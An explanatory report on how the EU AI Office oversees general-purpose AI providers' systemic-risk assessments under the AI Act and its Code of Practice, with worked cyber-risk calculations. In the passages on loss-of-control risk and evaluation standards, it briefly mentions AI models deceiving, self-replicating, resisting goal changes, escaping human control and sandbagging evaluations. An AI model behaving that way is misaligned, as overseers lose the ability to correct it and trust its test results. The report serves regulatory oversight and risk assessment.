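# How the EU AI Office scrutinises the risk models of general-purpose AI providers

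## What is the EU AI Office, and which AI models does it supervise?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Companies that put the most capable of these models on the European market must work out how the models could cause large-scale harm, take measures against it, and account for both to the AI Office. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger of such harm. A risk model is a structured account of how a systemic risk could materialise. The duty to produce risk models comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed.

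### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission set up the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), after EU legislators had reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 but before the Act was adopted. The office became part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's department for digital policy. Its tasks are to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, watch for unforeseen risks, investigate possible infringements and help prepare the Commission's decisions.

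The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3 of the Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the text, defines the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The office's staff may read a provider's documents and find them inadequate, but the Commission makes any formal decision, such as imposing a fine.

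The AI Act's rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a tool that screens job applicants, depend on what people use the system for, and national authorities supervise most of these systems. A general-purpose model has no single use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, explains that the rules for models therefore apply to the model itself, however it is later used. One model can underlie applications in all 27 member states at once, so national supervision would have meant 27 authorities examining the same model, each needing the same scarce specialists. The decision that established the AI Office makes a similar case in different terms, citing the need to build up expertise at Union level and to lay the foundations for a single system of governance.

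The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this division of labour. Its recitals restate that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit over AI systems, so that the office now supervises, with some exceptions, any system that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, as well as systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If the same company made a chatbot and trained its underlying model, the AI Office will thus usually supervise both.

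### General-purpose models and their providers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, regardless of how the provider distributes it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

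The article doesn't define "significant" or "wide" in numbers, but there is a rough figure in a recital to the Act. A model should count as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, a model limited to images, audio or video can also qualify if the medium is flexible enough.

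The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. This applies wherever the company is based, so OpenAI and Google are providers just as the French company Mistral is. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact instead of the provider. A company that builds its model into its own product and offers that product in the EU has normally placed the model on the market too, even if it never sells access to the model itself.

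### How a model comes to be classified

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Systemic risk is much narrower. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into everything built on it. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and an autonomous model that escapes human control.

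High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, it rises with each new frontier model, and the set of models with systemic risk can change without an amendment to the law.

The standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that is still in training. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps on numbers with a decimal point). Ten thousand processors, each performing 10^15 of these operations every second without interruption, would need less than twelve days to reach that threshold. In early 2025 the Commission estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros.

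Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Providers usually learn this well before training ends, because they allocate computing power for large training runs far in advance. With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated.

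The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk if the provider should have notified it of the model but did not. It may do the same for a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider can ask for such a designation to be reassessed, but only after at least six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

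It is doubtful that the 10^25 threshold still picks out the right models. The independent experts who drafted the Code's chapter on systemic risk raised the problem in July 2025, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than compute. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, without a new law, but it was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026. A later section covers risky models that escape classification.

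### What Article 55 demands

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in their current wording:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
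- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

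Providers that release a model openly, with its parameters free for anyone to download, are exempt from some of the general documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The requirements for risk models derive from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act states in a single clause. The clause does not specify a method, format or standard of quality for the assessment, because the legislators left the detail to the Code. The Act comes closest to a specification in Article 56, on codes of practice, which calls for measures that take account of the possible ways in which systemic risks may "emerge and materialise along the AI value chain".

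### The Code of Practice

The AI Office organised the drafting, but thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs with backgrounds in computer science, AI governance and law wrote the text. They led four working groups and had to reconcile comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

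The Code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. It turns the duty to assess those risks into a sequence of steps, including systemic risk modelling.

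Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that there were 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The list has since changed. An earlier version on the European Commission's website had 28 names, and the latest has 21, including Anthropic. The eight no longer listed, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, are not known as developers of frontier models, so their absence matters little for systemic risk.

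Elon Musk's company xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has made the same commitments on systemic risk as the full signatories, but must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta declined to sign any of the Code. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path, Kroet reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, though their absence is weaker evidence of refusal than Meta's public statement. According to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), the US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

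Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a European harmonised standard exists. A provider that met such a standard would have a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to treat it as compliant in the areas the standard covers unless there was proof to the contrary. The Code confers no such presumption. A signatory that has carried out every measure has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient.

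Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must carry out the same assessment as Google and find its own way to show that the assessment is adequate. When the European Commission invited signatures, it announced that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the Code.

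The Omnibus further reduced the Code's potential legal weight, though only slightly. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The legislators removed that power on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" anyway. A code's status now depends on a published Commission assessment that it is adequate, and the Commission has published one for this Code. Article 55 still refers to an "approved code of practice", apparently because the wording was left over, but the amending regulation's recitals confirm that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate.

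### When the rules apply

The duties of providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year nobody could enforce them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the article on fines for these providers was delayed. The Commission's enforcement powers were also delayed. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

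The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the powers began, and left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A transitional rule still limits what the AI Office can enforce, because providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the drafters of the Safety and Security chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical of the models on the EU market that the chapter was meant for. All three have the 2027 deadline.

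## What does modelling a systemic risk require of a provider?

Article 55 obliges providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter set out a procedure. A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, describes how each could lead to harm, gathers evidence, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must complete the whole procedure at least once before placing the model on the market.

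Risk modelling in the narrow sense is a single measure in the middle of this procedure and takes up only a few lines of the chapter. Most of what goes into a risk model comes from the measures around it. The steps may overlap and repeat, so a provider that finds an unexpected ability in testing can go back and write new scenarios before it estimates the risk.

### Which risks a provider must consider

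Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must assess four risks, even if it doubts that its model poses them. The text of the chapter, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, calls them specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise if a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. The help could come at any stage, from design and acquisition to release.
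- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute by finding software vulnerabilities automatically or by writing the code that exploits them.
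- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions. The chapter singles out long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence.

For weapons and for cyber offence, the chapter's test is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. The chapter does not define "significantly", but both parts of the test are comparisons, so a provider needs some idea of what attackers could do without its model.

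The provider must also search for other systemic risks. It lists candidates from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition. It must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It then narrows the list by examining the nature and sources of each risk. Besides the Act's own criteria for systemic risk, the provider considers how quickly the harm could occur, whether it would be irreversible, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm.

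The chapter's catalogue of risk sources includes 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. A capability is something a model can do, such as plan over a long period or recognise that someone is testing it. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as deceive, hallucinate or discriminate. An affordance is something the model's configuration and surroundings allow, such as access to tools or physical systems. The other factors are circumstances outside the model, such as the number of users, the security of the provider's infrastructure and the balance between attackers and defenders.

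Different risks arise from different combinations of these sources. Suppose a model can break into a company's network. A criminal needs only a way round the safeguards to misuse that capability. For the model to break in against its operator's wishes, it would also need a propensity to act that way and a connection to the network. A provider that measures only capabilities can therefore say something about misuse but very little about loss of control.

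### The dispute over fundamental rights

Discrimination and invasion of privacy are not among the four specified risks, although the Act lists fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objected when the Code's third draft moved these risks to an optional list. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that a recital to the Act explicitly mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. A joint letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), made the same complaint about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

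The final text is firmer, requiring a signatory searching for other risks to draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and both kinds of abusive imagery. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, counted the provisions on fundamental rights as a success, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But he also joined other members of Parliament in accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human-rights group WITNESS, calls the final Code a significant step towards embedding fundamental rights in the governance of these models.

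In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) acknowledge that Measure 2.1 could bring fundamental rights back into the assessment. They consider this uncertain because they expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four specified risks. Of those four, only harmful manipulation refers to fundamental rights.

Hacker and colleagues' legal analysis gives a stronger reason for doubt. A systemic risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they distinguish three possible meanings of that phrase. If it refers to a category of risk, hardly anything qualifies, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. Almost everything qualifies, including discrimination and hallucination, if advanced models only need to have the capability in question. They would like a more open definition,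 but conclude that a middle reading prevails, under which the risk must be markedly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest. Biased assessments of job applicants could fail this test however many people they harmed, because an older model can produce them about as readily as a new one.

The duty to search for risks thus answers the charge that the Code ignores fundamental rights, but it only requires a provider to consider risks to them. A provider may examine discrimination and stop after concluding that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, whereas it must take cyber offence through every later step.

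### Scenarios and evidence

Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops systemic risk scenarios for each risk it has identified, each describing one way the risk might materialise. For cyber offence, one scenario could be a criminal gang using the model to break into small companies and hold their data to ransom, and another could be a state agency using it to disable a power grid. The provider needs to treat these separately because the attackers' skills, the defences and the damage all differ.

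The chapter requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but sets no minimum. This gives the provider a good deal of influence over the result, since its risk model will omit any pathway the provider doesn't write down. A later section explains how a reviewer can look for missing scenarios.

The choice of scenario also determines how thoroughly the provider must test the model. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities, which is known as elicitation, at least as well as the malicious actors in the scenario could. If those actors are amateurs, a few well-written prompts may be enough. If they are a professional group, the evaluators may have to give the model better tools and more computing time, or train it further on relevant material.

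Under Measure 3.1, the evidence includes "model-independent information", which a provider can gather from research literature, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews or surveys of the people affected. In the ransom scenario, the provider would use these sources to learn how many gangs exist, how often they attack and what their victims lose.

Measure 3.2 covers evaluations of the model itself. Providers can use benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), red-teaming, simulations or human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. They must include some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. An appendix requires evaluations to meet three scientific standards:

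- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test. Too few runs would undermine it, as would test questions that had leaked into the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Evaluators must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They need enough time and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

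External validity matters most for risk modelling. An AI model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles will not succeed in 60% of attacks on real companies, where a solution may not exist and defenders may be monitoring the network. A large part of risk modelling is working out what a test score implies about the real world.

### What counts as state-of-the-art modelling

The chapter's glossary defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways through which a systemic risk" from a model "might materialise". Under Measure 3.3, the provider must build on its scenarios, take into account the information it has gathered and use methods that are at least state of the art. A provider that reports its test scores and declares the risk low has not modelled the risk, because it has left out the chain of events through which the model could lead to harm.

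The glossary describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so matching competitors is not enough. The standard also rises as research advances, so a method that was adequate in 2025 may be inadequate for a model released in 2027. A recital allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

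The chapter does not name any approved modelling methods or a body that keeps a list of them. It is also unclear whether a technique belongs to the forefront as soon as researchers publish it or only after others have shown that it works. A provider must still be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, again with state-of-the-art methods. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the examples range from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. It is debatable whether a provider may still give a one-word estimate if the best available method for a risk produces numbers. The chapter states the requirement for state-of-the-art methods separately from the permitted formats, so it fits the wording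 better to read the list of formats as governing only how an estimate is expressed. On that reading, even a one-word estimate needs a state-of-the-art analysis behind it. A provider could also argue that the list itself is enough to permit the one-word estimate.

Other industries have long had methods for building risk scenarios and quantifying them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two classic ways of building scenarios. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it, while an event tree starts from an initial event and follows its possible consequences forwards. Analysts then attach numbers to the scenarios, often with the help of experts where data are lacking. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur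 less than once in a billion flight hours, a limit it can enforce only because engineers can estimate the rate.

Such numbers are easier to obtain for cybersecurity than for the other specified risks, but still not easy. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), data are scarce, the field changes quickly and attacks can spread between systems. Insurers nevertheless press for monetary estimates, and a method called FAIR already provides them by splitting a cyber risk into measurable factors.

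Methods for modelling AI risk are new and differ in what they measure, and Murray and colleagues discuss several. Wisakanto and colleagues use coarse bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues draw on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to examine what each stage of a cyberattack costs and how far AI reduces the cost of the most expensive stages. A provider could cite any of these methods as state of the art.

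### An invented cyber example

A simple calculation shows what a quantitative risk model contains. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year on European companies, that 5% of the attempts succeed and that each success causes €10 million of damage. The expected yearly loss is the product of the four factors:

expected loss = groups × attempts per group × success rate × damage per attack

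Now suppose a new model saves the groups time and improves their technique. They make three attempts a year instead of two, and their success rate rises to 8%, or perhaps only to 6%.

| Invented figures | Without the model | With the model, 8% success | With the model, 6% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Success rate | 5% | 8% | 6% |
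| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 24 | 18 |
| Damage per attack | €10 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Expected yearly loss | €100 million | €240 million | €180 million |

The model adds €140 million to the expected loss in one case and €80 million in the other. The difference comes entirely from two percentage points in the success rate. With three attempts and the old success rate of 5%, the loss would be €150 million, and with two attempts and a success rate of 8% it would be €160 million. Because the factors multiply, the two changes together raise the loss from €100 million to €240 million, an increase of €140 million, while their separate increases add up to €110 million.

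Evaluations help a provider most in estimating the success rate. In an uplift study or a simulated company network, testers can compare how often attackers succeed with and without the model. But they measure success against defences they have built, and an expert has to judge how closely these resemble the defences of real companies. The original 5% must come from incident records and people who know them, because testing the new model can't show how often attackers succeeded before it existed.

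The number of attempts is harder to estimate. A test can show that the model cuts the work on an attack by a third, but whether a gang spends the time it saves on more attacks, bigger targets or neither depends on how criminals behave, which the test doesn't measure. Estimates of the number of groups and the damage per attack depend even more on outside information and expert judgement. In the example both stay constant by assumption, but a capable model might attract new groups, and better attacks might do more damage.

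The calculation would also need to include safeguards. If they kept half of the groups from using the model, the 50 groups without the model would still cause 5 successful attacks and the 50 with access would cause 12, for an expected loss of €170 million. The provider would need separate evidence that the safeguards stop half of the groups, such as tests in which skilled people try to get round them.

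### A published model of ransomware attacks

The non-profit SaferAI has built a much more detailed version of this calculation with outside experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then discarding those that were unrealistic, rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. The underlying methodology is meant to work for all four of the Code's specified risks, but its authors have so far tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

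Each scenario has the same four factors as the invented example. The main refinement is in the success rate. The authors break an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. The overall probability is then a chain:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

They publish the full calculation for one scenario, in which skilled criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Before counting any effect of AI, preparation always succeeds, and the nine remaining steps each have a probability of success between 50% and 90%. For example, gaining entry through a vulnerable web application has a 60% chance of success, and running malicious code on the victim's machines has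 a 50% chance. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives an overall success rate of 6.4%.

By the same arithmetic, a small improvement at every step can matter more than a large improvement at one. If AI raised the probability of success at each of the nine steps by a tenth of its value, the overall success rate would more than double, to about 15%, yet an evaluator who tested each ability separately might find nothing alarming.

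With 10 groups, 200 attempts per group and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the baseline loss is roughly $102 million a year. The estimate of 10 groups depends heavily on judgement. Murray and colleagues start with an estimated 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware operators. They assume that 200 are sufficiently skilled groups, that 40% of these attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software vulnerability, which leaves about 10. Their plausible ranges are 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group.

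To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step with access to an AI system that can solve a particular task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert and weeks or months of intermittent work.

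The other eight scenarios relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five experts with different backgrounds. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which produced a distribution of possible losses instead of one figure. Each run used a single expert's values to avoid mixing an optimist's guess about one factor with a pessimist's guess about another.

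In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year with those systems, and $196 million with a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The uncertainty ranges are far wider than the gap between these two figures. With the October 2025 systems, the 5th percentile was about $9 million and the 95th about $1.7 billion. The $103 million is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness does not show that AI made almost no difference. The baseline is simply the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a distribution with a long tail of larger losses.

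The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Across the whole ransomware model, the increase in risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figure. It is currently impossible to tell which group is right, because no data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks.

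The benchmarks also measure some parts of a real attack poorly. Neither tests social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access. For the final negotiation over the ransom, the authors used Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might at least indicate how well the attackers had encrypted the data, and they concede that this is not ideal. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, which tends to overstate the risk where safeguards work. They model defenders' responses in less detail, which also tends to overstate the risk if defenders adopt AI quickly.

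Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most. The AI Office would therefore find it hard to fault a provider for declining to base a release decision on an estimate that spans two orders of magnitude. It could more reasonably expect the provider to set out the steps of an attack, its assumptions about attackers and its reasons for believing that a test score is reassuring. These do not depend on a precise result, and they let outsiders find exactly where they disagree.

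### Monitoring after release

A risk model made before release contains guesses about how people will use the AI model. Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep collecting information once the model is on the market, so that it can tell whether the risk is still acceptable. The provider can draw on reports from users, rewards for people who find flaws, known malware, online forums, or logs analysed in a way that protects privacy. If the provider's own products use the model, it must also monitor the model in those products.

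In the invented example, monitoring could show, though imperfectly, whether attackers make more attempts with the model's help. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can look for suspicious use, but it has far less information when people download the parameters and run the model themselves.

Independent researchers are supposed to fill some of the gaps. The provider must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). This duty does not apply if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than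 30 business days.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code does not define how much systemic risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, each provider must set its own criteria and justify them in its Safety and Security Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risk. For the four specified risks, the criteria must be measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so a provider that recognises discrimination as a systemic risk can still treat it less strictly.

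Providers must define the tiers in terms of capabilities, which they can test for before release. A lower tier for cyber offence might be the ability to carry out known attacks on poorly protected systems, and a higher one the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Murray and colleagues object to relying on such thresholds because a capability is only the source of a risk. In the invented example, a model that raises the success rate to 8% leads to an expected loss of €240 million if 100 groups use it and €24 million if 10 do, but its capability, and therefore its tier, is the same in both cases. The Code partly meets this objection by allowing, but not requiring, providers to include risk estimates in their tiers.

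The provider must also add a safety margin, choosing a size that is appropriate. The margin has to allow for possible changes in the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment. It also has to allow for errors in the assessment, for instance because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do, and for the chance that somebody will defeat the safeguards.

A margin can decide whether a provider accepts a model. If the provider in the example had set a ceiling of €200 million in expected yearly losses, it would reject the model at a success rate of 8% and accept it at 6%, where the estimate is €180 million. Adding a 25% margin would raise that estimate to €225 million, and the provider would reject the model at both rates. The provider must apply its criteria to each risk and to the overall systemic risk. The chapter gives no guidance on how to add up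 risks as different as a ransomware wave and a loss of control.

If the risks are acceptable, the provider may proceed. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon will not be, Measure 4.2 requires it to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment, starting with the identification of risks, before it proceeds. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a provider could have to stop work on an unreleased model. The provider itself decides whether to proceed and must justify its decision to the AI Office afterwards.

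## What must providers send the AI Office, and when?

A provider that decides to release a model must explain the decision in a Safety and Security Model Report and send it to the AI Office without being asked. The provider must also send its Framework, which describes its general methods, and a report on any serious incident involving the model. It keeps most other risk assessment records on file and provides them only if the AI Office requests them.

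Only signatories of the Code have committed to this schedule. A provider that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must still notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk and report serious incidents, because the Act requires both. Such a provider has no fixed list of other documents to send without being asked.

### The Framework

Measure 1.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists what a Framework must contain. The provider must describe in general terms how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks, and justify its criteria for accepting them. It must set out which safeguards it would need at each risk tier and who in the company is responsible. It must also explain when it will run lighter tests between full assessments, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to release a model.

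For each risk with tiers, the Framework must also include an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, along with the assumptions behind it. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could therefore learn of a dangerous capability months before there is a Model Report about it.

The provider must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of "confirming" it, which means approving it under the provider's own governance procedures. The same deadline applies to updates, which need a log of what changed and why.

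At least every 12 months after release, the provider must assess whether the Framework still suits its models and whether it has followed its own rules. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think that either is in serious doubt. The assessment must list any lapses and the reasons for them. But the duty to notify the AI Office covers only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may learn of a lapse only if it asks for the assessment.

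METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer. A model reaches the framework's tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the parameters. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

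The lighter tests take place each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training and before new teams get access, among other points. METR left the forecasts blank, with spaces for a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile. It also left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, although it suggested safeguards for that risk.

In its example, METR includes sample risk scenarios, such as a computer worm that spreads through critical systems and causes "$X billion" of damage, but marks them as optional in a Framework. The AI Office could therefore learn from a complete Framework which capability would trigger stronger safeguards, but not how the provider expects the harm to occur. In a November 2025 revision of the example, METR says it does not believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

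### The Model Report

The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model, or to several if the provider can't explain the assessment of one without the others. It has five parts:

- The model description covers the architecture, training, capabilities and expected use, the differences between versions, and the principles the provider wants the model to follow.
- The reasons for proceeding include a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the size of the safety margins and an account of how the company took its decision.
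- The documentation of risks and safeguards contains the results of the assessment and describes the measures for safety and security.
- The external reports come from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.
- The section on changes in the risk landscape covers developments that could affect how anyone assesses or mitigates systemic risk, such as a more efficient architecture or a chain of thought that humans find harder to read.

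The risk model belongs in the third part. Measure 7.3 requires "a description of the results of their systemic risk modelling", but does not specify its length or format. It also calls for any information relevant to understanding the results. Without that second requirement, a provider could summarise its conclusions and withhold its calculations. In the previous section's invented ransomware example, nobody could understand the expected loss of €240 million without knowing that it was based on an assumed 100 criminal groups and a success rate of 8%. The AI Office would have a good argument that such assumptions belong in the report, but a weaker claim to the spreadsheet behind them.

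The requirements for evaluations are much more specific. The provider must report all relevant results and explain how it designed, ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples let a reviewer look for signs that a test was too easy or that the model refused the task. Providers have no equivalent duty for risk modelling, such as including one scenario worked through in full.

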